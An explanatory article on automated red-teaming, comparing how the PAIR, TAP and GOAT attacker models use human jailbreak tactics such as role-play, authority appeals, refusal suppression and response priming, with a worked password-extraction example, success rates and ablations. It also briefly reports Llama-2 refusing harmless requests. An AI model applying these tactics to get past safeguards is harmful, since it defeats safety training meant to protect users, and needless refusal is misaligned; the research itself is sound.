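# Human tactic lists in the prompts of attacker language models

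## What is an attacker model, and what is written in its prompt?

An attacker model is a language model that writes prompts meant to make a second language model, the target model, comply with a request it should refuse. Researchers use attacker models to test safety training, which they call automated red-teaming. In many designs, the attacker's instructions include a tactic list, which is a set of ways to frame a request that people had already found to get past refusals, such as role-play, logical appeal or appeal to authority. Some lists include sample attacks, while others give little more than the tactics' names. Some attackers get no list, which lets researchers study what the list contributes.

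### Why a target model refuses

Refusals come from the later stages of training. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of training. Pre-training on a very large dataset gives the model general language ability. Supervised fine-tuning then adapts it to particular tasks, and reinforcement learning from human feedback shifts its responses towards what people prefer.

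*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early project at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example of that feedback. Crowdworkers talked with an assistant and, after each turn, picked the more harmful of two candidate replies. The researchers used these choices to train a scoring model, then trained the assistant to earn good scores. The scoring model also covered helpfulness, because an assistant can easily look harmless by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

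A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the typical case, in which the model refuses a question asked plainly but answers the same question when it is placed inside a jailbreak.

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gives two reasons why the framing of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. The first is competing objectives. Training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so a prompt can pair a forbidden request with innocent-looking instructions that encourage the model to comply. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. In this field,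 a tactic is a general way of framing a request to exploit one of these weaknesses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same two reasons and hypothesises that tactics a model resists individually may work in combination.

### From hand-written attacks to attacker models

Verma and colleagues trace red-teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary. People also did the first red-teaming of language models. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, most of whom earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection may be less varied than one would expect for its size.

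Earlier that year, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that the expense of human testers limits the number and diversity of attacks. They had a language model write half a million questions from a one-line prompt, then put the questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Only 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but the model had written so many that this came to 18,444.

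The other argument for using a language model as the attacker is speed. Testing by hand cannot keep pace with the release of new models, according to *AutoRISE* (2026), and past public jailbreaks suggest that hand-written prompts can quickly stop working. When Shen and colleagues tried their collection on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 0.1. Yet changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. A language model can easily do this rewording, which is tedious for a person.

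*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still described human attackers as often the most effective, especially against defences that change or depend on context. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed people who attack models by hand for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), and they warn that automation loses part of a craft that rests on tacit knowledge. A tactic list can be seen as an attempt to write down some of that knowledge for a machine to use.

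### Attacker, target and judge

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called PAIR, in which an attacker model writes a prompt and a target model replies. A judge, which may be another model or a simple rule, then decides whether the reply counts as a success. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The loop stops at the first success or when it reaches the limit on attempts. In TAP, a related design, the judge is called the evaluator. The attacker's system prompt, the instructions it receives before the exchange starts, contains the goal and the tactic list, if there is one.

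A query is one prompt sent to the target. The success rate is the share of test requests for which at least one attack within the budget succeeds, according to the judge. Some researchers instead define it as the proportion of attempts that succeed (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026, *What Counts as Attack Success?*). Suppose an attacker sends 20 prompts for each of ten requests, and only five prompts succeed, each for a different request. The success rate is then 50% if counted by request, but 2.5% if counted by attempt.

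Chao and colleagues also report queries per success, the average number of queries over the requests where the attack worked. This average excludes failed requests, so it can be misleading on its own. Claude-1 was harder to attack than GPT-4, with a success rate of 3% compared with 48%, but its average was lower, at 13.7 queries per success compared with 23.7.

All of these numbers depend on the judge. Wan and colleagues gave the same replies to eight automated judges drawn from published work. On 520 replies from one Llama-3 model, the judges' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator, one of the researchers, found 5.0%. The judges disagreed partly about what counts as harm, as when a model answered a request for fake news with an obvious joke. Some disagreements were plain errors, as when the judge with the highest rate flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.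 Success rates from different papers are therefore poor evidence about tactic lists unless the papers used the same judge. A comparison within one experiment is much better evidence.

### Where the tactics come from

Public forums are the oldest source of these tactics. Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that users shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks were long, averaging 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and often combined several tactics. On one site, JailbreakChat, users voted prompts up or down according to whether they worked, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses the net votes as a signal of each prompt's success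 over time.

Forum posts record the prompt but not the thinking behind it, which Inie and colleagues explored in 28 interviews in December 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees included people from Microsoft, Google and several universities, and one from a weed farm. From the interviews, the researchers identified 12 broad strategies and 35 specific techniques. Some change the form of the language, for instance by writing the request in code. Others use human persuasion, such as starting with a small harmless request and asking for slightly more each time. Still others invent a world with different rules or give the model a role in a story. The researchers classify claiming authority as a kind of role-play.

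Many of the techniques had stopped working by the time the study appeared. Inie and colleagues observe that techniques tend to go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them. This matters for writing a list, because "set the request in a fiction" may stay useful longer than any particular fiction.

Some tactics also come from research on persuasion. Yi Zeng and colleagues built a taxonomy of persuasion techniques from the social sciences, and Chao and colleagues cite it for the three tactics in PAIR's prompts: role-play, logical appeal and authority endorsement. Other tactics come from published attacks. For *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), the researchers took attack definitions from human testing and earlier papers and put them directly in the attacker's prompt. Adding a tactic this way requires only more text and no retraining, which is probably a large part of the appeal.

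### Three levels of guidance

A harmless case makes the differences between attacker prompts easier to see. Suppose a target's system prompt contains a made-up password, "copper heron", and an instruction to keep it secret. The attacker's goal is to get the target to reveal it. The judge is a rule that searches each reply for those two words. Human testers use stand-ins of the same sort: one of the people in the interview study wrote a system prompt with a secret "Final Answer" in it, so that he could tell at once whether an attack had worked. (Even this judge involves a choice. It would miss a reply that spelled the password backwards.)

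**Goal only.** The attacker's prompt describes the job, states the goal, and fixes the format of the answer. It may also report how earlier attempts scored. It gives no advice on method, so the attacker is unguided. If the goal is to get a password, the attacker's first message might simply ask for it. After a refusal it has to try something else, such as claiming to have forgotten the password, and the next score is its only evidence of whether that helped. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) describes a recent attacker of roughly this kind. Its input is a safety policy or an example of the unwanted behaviour, with no human strategies. To encourage variety, it also receives prompts that succeeded earlier and an instruction to move to new topics.

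The prompt can also list tactics, with a line or so on each. Role-play means placing the request inside a fictional scene. Logical appeal means giving reasons why sharing the password would be sensible, and appeal to authority means writing as someone entitled to know it. The attacker model still has to turn "a fictional scene" into an actual message about copper herons.

Some prompts name tactics and also give worked examples of them. For role-play, a sample message might set up a story in which one lighthouse keeper hands the night watch to another and has to pass on the password. The prompt would then explain in a sentence that the target may treat the line as dialogue to complete and overlook the instruction to keep a secret. PAIR's prompts are of this type. Chao and colleagues say that their examples cover the response format, possible responses and improvements, and the reasons an attack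 may succeed.

A worked example teaches the attacker model a tactic and also shows it what a well-formed answer looks like. Deleting the examples removes both, so if the success rate then drops, the loss of human know-how may not be the cause.

Even an unguided attacker may know some jailbreaks. People have posted jailbreaks on public websites since late 2022, and a model pre-trained on web pages from after that date may well have learned some of them. The three levels describe only what the prompt supplies, not what the attacker learned in training, which is much harder to measure.

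### Two expectations about the list

A list of tactics spares the attacker from rediscovering what people already know. According to *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), an attacker that is given no tactics must work out its own by trial and error. It may find some that nobody has documented, but one system that stored its discoveries for reuse had found only a few dozen new tactics over many trials. In the password example, one line of instruction could tell the attacker that fiction sometimes works, which an unguided attacker would have to use queries to learn.

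The argument against giving the attacker a list is that it may confine the attacker to tactics people already know. *AutoRISE* makes a related criticism of earlier attackers, which refine individual prompts within a fixed strategy. *Jailbreak-Zero* warns that human-designed strategies may become less useful as safety policies change. Developers can also read the forums, and Inie and colleagues note that open sharing makes it easier for them to fix the vulnerabilities. If safety training generalises as poorly as *Jailbroken* suggests, a target trained against well-known tactics should resist those but remain vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. An attacker with an old list would then use its attempts on the tactics the target resists best.

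Both expectations can be right, since they concern different measurements. If the tactic list saves the attacker model effort, the model should need fewer queries and succeed more often when few queries are allowed. The list may also confine the model to the tactics it contains, which should make the attacks less varied and perhaps less successful against targets trained on the same tactics.

The confinement argument assumes that an attacker without a list would try a wider range of tactics, which is not guaranteed. Perez and colleagues gave their attacker no tactics and trained one version with rewards for drawing offensive replies. That version succeeded with more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of all its questions contained the word "invisible", because it kept repeating one question that worked, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

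## How do PAIR, TAP and GOAT use the tactics they are given?

PAIR, TAP and GOAT all give an attacker model tactics that people found first, but they differ in who picks the tactic for a given prompt. PAIR's 2024 version assigns one tactic to each run of the attacker. TAP's attacker works from a single prompt with mixed advice, and GOAT's attacker chooses from a list of seven tactics before every message. The three systems also search differently, which is another reason not to compare their published success rates directly.

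### PAIR's loop

Chao and colleagues built PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) to use only the target model's replies, so it also works on models whose developers keep the parameters private.

PAIR runs the loop of attack, reply and verdict described earlier, but its verdict is a score from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 10 (a full answer to the forbidden request). GPT-4 was the judge in the first version of PAIR, and only a 10 counted as a success. Chao and colleagues call one run of the loop a "stream".

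The attacker's context includes everything that has happened in its stream. The target receives only the newest prompt, in a new conversation, so an earlier refusal can't make it more likely to refuse again. The drawback is that each prompt has to succeed on its own, which rules out tactics that build up over several messages.

In the copper heron password example from the previous section, the attacker might begin by asking for a story in which a librarian says the password to open a locked room. The target might write the story but have the librarian whisper the password out of earshot. A judge might score this response 3, since the target went along with the fiction but kept the secret. The attacker could then note that the story never needed the actual words, and ask for a version in which they appear on a brass plate above the door. A simple search for "copper heron" would have given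 the first story the same score as a flat refusal, so the attacker would have learned less from the attempt.

### What PAIR's attacker reads

The attacker's system prompt is a template of about a page. It opens with the attacker's role as a red-teaming assistant and a note that the target won't see earlier attempts. Two blanks follow, one for the goal and one for the opening words of an ideal reply, such as "Sure, here is the password". The advice on tactics comes next and is the part that differs most between versions.

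After the advice, the template requires the attacker to return two pieces of text. The "improvement" is a few sentences on how the target reacted and what to change, and the "prompt" is the new attack. Only the prompt goes to the target. Writing the improvement makes the attacker reason about its last failure before it tries again, and Chao and colleagues found that the success rate dropped when they left this step out. On the first attempt there is no failure to discuss, so with open models the program fills in an empty improvement and the attacker continues from there.

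The rest of the template consists of examples. Two sample replies show the attacker what a refusal and a success look like. Sample self-assessments show how to react to a score. For instance, the attacker should add more disguise after a score of 1 and return to the goal after a score of 2 for going off topic. The template ends with two sample attacks, each with a short explanation of why it should work.

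Those explanations are theories about the target. One sample is a story that puts the target in the role of a desperate writer, and its explanation is that fiction distances the request from reality and the emotional pressure works on the model's empathy. Another is a word game that replaces sensitive words with innocent ones, and its explanation is that models have strict filters for particular words. Even if either theory is wrong, the sample can still be useful, because the attacker can copy the form of the attack.

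### From one prompt to three

Chao and colleagues released PAIR in October 2023 with a single attacker prompt. Its general advice was to disguise the sensitive words, set up a role-play, then try something creative that the target's training might not have covered. One sample attack used role-play and the other used word substitution. The prompt also included an instruction to try a new approach if the attacker was repeating an old one.

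By July 2024 there were three prompts, one each for role-playing, logical appeal and authority endorsement, and each stream used one of them.

The role-playing prompt is largely the same as the old prompt. It keeps the general advice and the role-play about a desperate writer, but replaces the word game with a second role-play, about a detective. It also keeps the advice to disguise sensitive words, so a "role-playing" stream may well use disguise too.

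The logical-appeal and authority prompts changed more. Each replaces the general advice with an instruction to use one tactic, either arguing persuasively for an answer or citing reputable bodies to make the request look legitimate. The role-playing sample attacks are templates with a blank for the task, which an attacker could fill in almost mechanically. The samples for the other two tactics are complete messages about particular requests, so the attacker has to work out the pattern and write its own.

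For the copper heron password, an attacker with the logical-appeal prompt might argue that a password nobody checks is likely to contain a typing error, so the target should read it back. With the authority prompt, it might cite a harbour master's handbook that recommends reading passwords aloud during drills.

These differences make the three prompts harder to compare. The role-playing prompt explicitly permits lying and emotional manipulation, and it encourages the attacker to change approach when it gets stuck. The authority prompt contains neither passage. If role-playing streams succeeded more often than authority streams, these passages could be part of the reason.

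An attacker also doesn't always use its assigned tactic, so a stream's label, which records the tactic in the instructions, may not describe the messages. In one conversation that Chao and colleagues print, the attacker has the authority prompt and is trying to get tips for cheating slot machines from Google's Gemini. Neither of its two messages cites an authority. The attacker instead claims to be doing academic research, an excuse that also appears at the end of the sample attacks in its prompt. It seems to have copied the excuse from those examples without following the instruction they were meant to illustrate.

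### The budget, and PAIR's results

The 2024 version of PAIR runs 30 streams of three steps each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request. If the program divides the streams equally among the three tactics, each tactic gets ten streams and at most 30 queries.

Chao and colleagues used more, shorter streams instead of fewer, longer ones. In tests on GPT-3.5, they found that the first or second prompt was the most likely to succeed and that each further step helped less. In streams of more than 50 steps, the attacker could get stuck in loops.

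Short streams probably make the system prompt more important. The attacker writes the first prompt of every stream without feedback, so it can draw only on its instructions and its training. If all 30 streams fail, 30 of the 90 queries are first prompts, and each stream has allowed only two revisions. An attacker might rediscover role-play by trial and error over 50 useful revisions, but it has much less opportunity to do so in two.

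The first version had a smaller budget, of 20 streams and 60 queries. Its attacker was Vicuna, an open model derived from Meta's Llama-2. Llama-2 itself was too cautious to use as the attacker and often refused harmless requests. For the test, Chao and colleagues picked 50 requests that covered the range of AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests with many near-duplicates. PAIR succeeded on all 50 when Vicuna was also the target. Its success rate was 72% against Google's PaLM-2, 62% against GPT-4 and 60% against GPT-3.5, but only 10% against Llama-2 and 6% against each of two early Claude models.

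The 2024 version had lower success rates on GPT-4 and Claude-1 (the 48% and 3% given earlier). However, its published conversations have Mixtral, another open model, as the attacker, so both the attacker model and the prompt changed. The lower rates therefore don't show that three prompts work less well than one.

The original PAIR paper mainly compared PAIR with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the target's internal parameters to search for a string of odd-looking characters. GCG made 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR's successful attacks took between 12 and 34 on average. This gap mostly reflects the difference between a language model writing sentences and an algorithm changing characters. The comparison did not include an attacker model without tactics.

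On Llama-2, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests and PAIR on 10%. Chao and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's extensive safety training protected it against attacks written in ordinary language. If so, the result fits the earlier argument about confinement. But GCG also had access to the model's internals and made thousands of times as many queries, and either advantage could explain its lead.

Chao and colleagues also tried PAIR's successful prompts on other models. Prompts found against GPT-4 worked on Vicuna 60% of the time and on PaLM-2 27% of the time, but never on Claude. Chao and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to the prompts' meaning, since prompts in ordinary language exploit weaknesses that many models share. In a direct comparison, PAIR's prompts transferred only slightly more often than GCG's. Of the prompts each method found against Vicuna, 6% of PAIR's and 4% of GCG's worked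 on GPT-4.

### TAP turns the loop into a tree

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR with a wider search. Its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), has four steps in each round.

1. The attacker writes several new versions of each prompt it is still working on.
2. The evaluator (TAP's judge) checks whether each version still asks for the same thing as the original request. The program deletes those that don't.
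3. The remaining prompts go to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies. A successful reply ends the search.
4. If none succeeds, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round and discards the others.

The off-topic check addresses a problem Mehrotra and colleagues found in PAIR, where most of the prompts the attacker wrote had lost the original request. An attacker working on the password might disguise its purpose so well that it ends up asking for a poem about wading birds. The target would write the poem, but the query would be wasted. After one off-topic prompt, the next was more likely to be off-topic too, even though the failure stayed in the conversation history.

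The tactics may cause the attacker's prompts to drift from the original request, since the instruction to disguise the request can conflict with the instruction to keep asking for it. PAIR's template includes a sample self-assessment that describes this mistake, but PAIR doesn't force the attacker to correct it. TAP removes prompts that have drifted before sending them to the target model.

In the main experiments, the attacker writes four versions of each prompt (the branching factor), the program keeps at most ten prompts between rounds (the width), and the search lasts at most ten rounds (the depth). These settings allow at most 340 queries, assuming the off-topic check removes nothing. The first round starts from one point and yields 4 prompts, and the second yields 16. The program then cuts these to ten, so each of the remaining eight rounds can yield at most 40, which gives 4 + 16 +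 8 × 40 = 340. Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser limit of 400 (10 × 4 × 10), calculated as though the tree were at full width from the start.

The tree is usually smaller. Suppose one of the first four prompts about the password is the poem about birds. The program deletes it and sends the other three. None succeeds, so all three go through to the second round, which yields 12 prompts instead of 16.

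TAP reduces to PAIR when its branching factor is one and it deletes no prompts. Each round then has a single prompt, which the attacker revises after each reply, so the tree is a single line equivalent to one PAIR stream. PAIR's designers recommend running many of these short streams in parallel.

Mehrotra and colleagues saw a lot of overlap between PAIR's streams, with many opening prompts following almost the same strategy. They suspect this happens because every attacker starts from the same conversation history. TAP asks for only four prompts from any one history, and each branch then builds its own history. PAIR later used three different prompts for its attackers, which would also reduce the overlap, at least between streams with different tactics, because those attackers no longer start from the same text.

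TAP's attacker has a single system prompt modeled on PAIR's original one. It describes the task, gives sample attacks with explanations of why they are likely to work, and requires the attacker to write out its reasoning before each new prompt. It doesn't reserve any of the search for a given tactic. TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts between rounds, so if four early role-plays score 5 and a logical argument scores 2, revisions of the role-plays may soon fill the tree. This is sensible when early scores predict eventual success, but otherwise TAP can discard a tactic that would have worked with another revision.

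### TAP's results against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The table also includes the success rates from PAIR's first version. The figures in brackets are the average number of queries per request, including requests where the attack failed.

| Target | PAIR, first version | PAIR, rerun beside TAP | TAP |
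|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) |
| Llama-2 7B | 10% | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 56% (37.7) | 76% (23.1) |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | not tested | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | 86% (27.6) | 98% (16.2) |
| Gemini Pro | not tested | 81% (11.3) | 96% (12.4) |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |

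TAP has the highest success rate on every target, but some of the gaps are small. With 50 requests, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The four-point gaps on Vicuna and Llama-2 are therefore weak evidence that TAP is better, while the 30-point gap on GPT-4 is much too large to be chance. The two PAIR columns show that results also vary between papers. On PaLM-2, the rerun scored 14 points higher than the original. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that randomness in the attacker and changes to the models over time may explain such differences.

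The methods did not have the same maximum budget, either. PAIR used exactly 60.0 queries per request on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, so 60 must have been its limit. TAP could use up to 340. On Claude 3 Opus it averaged 116, nearly twice PAIR's limit, so part of its lead there may come from more attempts. TAP averaged fewer queries than PAIR on the GPT models, but it may still have used well over 60 on a few difficult requests.

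The evaluator also affects the results. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 wrongly reported a success in 13% of the cases where there was none. When they labelled replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 40 points under automatic scoring to 18, which is still a clear win.

In a further test, a filter called Llama Guard replaced any reply from the target that it classed as unsafe with a refusal. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4, compared with PAIR's 39%. TAP cost less than three dollars per request on each commercial model tested.

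TAP's advantage over PAIR seems to come from its search. Both used the same attacker model with the same general kind of prompt, but TAP changed the search around it. TAP did worse without branching and needed more queries without the off-topic check. The comparison is therefore not evidence for or against the tactic list.

### GOAT's menu

Meta researchers introduced GOAT, the Generative Offensive Agent Tester, in October 2024. Its attacker holds a conversation with the target, whereas PAIR and TAP look for a single prompt that succeeds on its own. The researchers reasoned that ordinary users rarely perfect a single message. Instead, users try another approach after a refusal, often with tricks they have seen online.

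*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* lists seven tactics for the attacker model. Two of them control the wording of the reply. Response priming tells the target how to begin, and refusal suppression forbids common refusal phrases. Three others put the forbidden request next to something acceptable. Topic splitting places it among unrelated harmless tasks, dual response asks for a safe answer and an unsafe one together, and opposite intent asks the target to reverse what it has just said. The last two use fiction, either a hypothetical scenario or a persona for the target to adopt.

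Each tactic in GOAT's list has a name, a definition and sample conversations. The Meta researchers published the names and short definitions but withheld the full definitions and the samples to make misuse harder. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from rebuilding the exact prompt and testing which part of it makes the attacks succeed.

GOAT's attacker is given all seven tactics at once and may combine them. Before each message it writes an observation on the target's last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal, and a strategy for the next message. Only the message itself goes to the target. No judge scores the replies during the attack, so the attacker has to estimate its progress from them. According to the Meta researchers, GOAT therefore makes a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo, the rival attack they compared it with.

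In the copper heron password example, the attacker might start by asking the target to play a retired harbour pilot who loves to reminisce. Suppose the target plays along and mentions that the harbour had a secret password, but doesn't reveal it. The attacker's observation would be that the target has accepted the role and mentioned the secret unprompted. Its thought might be that the pilot needs a reason to be indiscreet, and its strategy might be dual response. The attacker could then ask for two diary entries by the pilot, one careful and one careless.

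That second message depends on the first still being in the target's context. Opposite intent also needs an earlier reply to reverse, and refusal suppression works better when there is a real refusal to respond to. These tactics would make little sense in PAIR or TAP, where each prompt starts a new conversation, so which human tactics are worth listing depends partly on the search method.

For the main test, the Meta researchers used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, with up to ten conversations per request and five attacker messages per conversation. At least one conversation succeeded for 97% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and for 88% with GPT-4 Turbo. The lowest rate was 85%, on Llama 2 7B.

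TAP's success rate on that same Llama 2 model was 4%. GOAT's list of tactics and its use of conversations may not explain the gap, because almost everything else was different too. GOAT's attacker had been trained to be helpful regardless of safety, so it was unlikely to refuse the task. The test requests also differed, as did the judges. GOAT used Llama 3 70B with instructions from JailbreakBench, while TAP used GPT-4 and required the top score of 10.

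Judge errors can also inflate a success rate over ten conversations more than a rate for single conversations. A request counts as a success if the judge flags any reply in any of the ten conversations, which can mean 50 replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. Over 50 harmless replies, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The actual error rate may be much lower, and real errors would tend to cluster on particular requests.

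### GOAT against Crescendo

The Meta researchers made a more informative comparison by testing GOAT and Crescendo under the same conditions. Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, relies on one tactic, in which the attacker opens with a harmless conversation, often about history or education, and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps.

The Meta researchers rebuilt Crescendo with its original prompts and its procedure for retrying after a refusal, but replaced its usual attacker, GPT-4, with the attacker model they used for GOAT. Both methods could send at most five messages per conversation. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* reports that GOAT had a higher success rate than Crescendo on every target, with either one or ten conversations per request.

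The limit of five messages makes this a somewhat unfair test of seven tactics against one, because a gradual approach like Crescendo suffers most from a short conversation. The Meta researchers found that Crescendo needed more turns to perform best. They had set the limit for every model so that conversations would fit in the memory of Llama 2 7B, the most restricted target. Given ten or fifteen messages, Crescendo might have caught up.

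The two attackers also had different instructions for reasoning, and GOAT's routine of observation, thought and strategy could help even an attacker with a single tactic. The result supports the narrower claim that a varied list of tactics, combined with this routine, beats slow escalation when the conversation has to be short. A better test of the list itself would keep GOAT's routine and limit the attacker to one tactic at a time. The prompt template in the appendix allows this, but the main results all use the full list.

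### One tactic, a mixture or a menu

Suppose developers have trained a target model thoroughly against role-play, so only an appeal to authority will make it reveal the password. The three ways of using a tactic list would then fail differently.

With one tactic per stream and an equal split, PAIR wastes up to 30 of its 90 queries on role-playing and another 30 on logical appeal. But the authority streams run regardless of which tactic the attacker would have chosen, so authority still gets tried even if the attacker would have chosen a worse one.

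An attacker with one mixed prompt has no such protection. Its samples may lead it to write one story after another, and the overlap that Mehrotra and colleagues noticed suggests that this happens. But the attacker can also drop a tactic that fails. In one conversation from PAIR's first version, PaLM-2 refused two role-plays, and the attacker then switched to a puzzle, which worked. An attacker told to use role-play in every message would have had less reason to try the puzzle.

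GOAT's attacker can also switch tactics, and it can check the list in its prompt for ones it hasn't tried. It still uses some tactics more than others, and its successful conversations usually opened with a hypothetical scenario. A poor opening is harder to recover from than in PAIR, because the target's refusal stays in the conversation and the attacker has only four messages left. A list of tactics is also harder for the attacker model to use. The Meta researchers note that the instructions are long, and that attackers sometimes answered the strategy directly instead of carrying it out.

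The choice also affects what researchers can learn afterwards. Separate streams give a success rate for each assigned tactic, subject to the slot-machine problem. With a mixed prompt, somebody has to read the attacks and classify them. GOAT's attacker names its tactics as it goes, which helps, but the names can be imprecise. In one published conversation, it writes that it will use persona modification "to create a hypothetical scenario", which is a different tactic.

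The human contribution is also easier to remove from some prompts than others. PAIR's 2024 design would have little reason to use three separate prompts without its assigned tactics, and GOAT's attacker would have to name a strategy without a list to choose from. In a mixed prompt, a researcher can delete the sample attacks and their explanations without changing the general advice, the format or the search. Chao and colleagues ran that experiment on PAIR's original prompt.

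## What happens when the worked examples are removed?

Without its sample attacks, PAIR succeeded on 76% of requests instead of 93%. Chao and colleagues compared the attacker's full prompt with one version that had no sample attacks and another that didn't ask for the "improvement", the short self-assessment that the attacker normally writes before each new prompt. They tested each version on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with Mixtral as the attacker, Vicuna as the target and Llama Guard as the judge.

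| Attacker's prompt | Success rate | Queries per success | Total queries spent per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93% (86–97%) | 13.0 | about 20 |
| No sample attacks | 76% (67–83%) | 14.0 | about 42 |
| No self-assessment | 87% (79–92%) | 14.7 | about 28 |

The bracketed ranges and the last column are calculated from the published figures. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a rate measured on 100 requests could plausibly be from the true rate.

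The 17-point drop without sample attacks has an interval of about 7 to 27 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The drop without the self-assessment is only 6 points, and its interval runs from a 2-point gain to a 14-point loss. Chao and colleagues interpret this smaller drop as a sign that reasoning before each attempt helps the attacker. They may be right, but an experiment would need nearly 400 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 93% to 87%.

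All three versions were tested on the same 100 requests, so a better analysis would look at which requests changed from success to failure. The published totals don't show this, but the complete prompt failed on only seven requests, so the prompt without samples can have gained at most seven, in which case it lost 24. Even that split would occur by chance only about once in 300 tries. The 6-point drop would be hard to explain by chance only if the attacker had lost six requests and gained none.

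In PAIR's main results, however, the complete prompt had a success rate of 88% rather than 93% with the same attacker, target and requests, and it took 10.0 queries per success. Some variation is normal because the attacker picks its words partly at random, and the two runs may also have used different versions of the prompt. Measured from 88%, the drop without sample attacks shrinks to 12 points, with an interval of about 1 to 23, and the drop without the self-assessment shrinks to 1 point.

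Chao and colleagues call the loss from removing the samples "modest". It more than tripled the number of failed requests, from 7 to 24.

### What queries per success leaves out

The average number of queries per success understates how much efficiency fell without the sample attacks. It rose only from 13.0 to 14.0, but it covers only successful requests, and most of the extra queries went to requests that failed.

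If every failed request used all 90 queries in PAIR's budget, the total spent for each success is

m + 90 × (1 − p) / p,

where m is the published queries per success and p is the success rate. For the complete prompt this gives 13.0 + 90 × 0.07 / 0.93, or 19.8 queries. Without the sample attacks it gives 14.0 + 90 × 0.24 / 0.76, or 42.4. The cost of a success more than doubled, and nearly all of the increase came from requests that the published average ignores.

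The two runs of the complete prompt look more alike under the same formula. They took 13.0 and 10.0 queries per success, a gap three times as large as the one between the prompts with and without samples. Their totals are 19.8 and 22.3, which are closer together and far below 42.4.

Queries per success can also hide a slowdown on the remaining successes. Suppose the 17 lost requests were the hardest ones, and the complete prompt had needed 30 queries (a made-up figure) for each. It would have averaged 9.2 queries on the other 76. Removing the samples would therefore have slowed the attacker from 9.2 to 14.0 queries on the same requests, but the published averages would still be 13.0 with the samples and 14.0 without them. This problem arises whenever the weaker attacker fails mainly on the harder requests.

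### Why the sample attacks may have helped

The obvious explanation is the loss of human know-how. The examples also show the attacker the answer format, but that is probably a minor factor here, because the instructions describe the format too, and when the attacker is an open model such as Mixtral, PAIR's program writes the first few characters of each answer. The program also cuts the answer off at the closing bracket, before the model can add stray text.

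The examples may also make the attacker more willing to do the job, since a model that has just read two jailbreaks may be less likely to refuse to write a third. This effect is probably also small with Mixtral, which, according to Chao and colleagues, lacks the safety training of GPT-3.5.

Chao and colleagues report, as an anecdotal observation, that the attacks became more direct and less creative without the examples. This fits the know-how explanation, since safety training prepares a target to refuse direct requests.

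Know-how could still mean either that the attacker learns from a sample how role-play works and then writes better role-plays of its own, or that it copies the sample and fills in the blank. In the copper heron example, the attacker could take the story of the two lighthouse keepers and change little more than the names. If most of the 17 points came from copying, the experiment would mainly show that two particular human-written jailbreaks worked on Vicuna. Counting how many successful prompts closely follow a sample would help distinguish these explanations.

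The judge, Llama Guard, also adds some uncertainty. It reads both the attacker's prompt and the target's reply, so a change in prompt style could affect its verdicts even if the replies were equally harmful. Chao and colleagues found that it missed 47% of the jailbreaks identified by a majority of three human annotators, so this effect could be large.

The paper doesn't make clear how much text was deleted. It refers in one place to removing the examples of adversarial prompts and in another to omitting "response examples", which could also include the sample self-assessments.

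### TAP's simpler prompt

TAP's success rate barely fell in a similar test. Mehrotra and colleagues gave its attacker a simpler prompt and ran it against GPT-4 Turbo in their usual set-up, with 50 requests. The success rate was 82%, compared with 84% for the full prompt, a difference of one request. However, the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 35.0.

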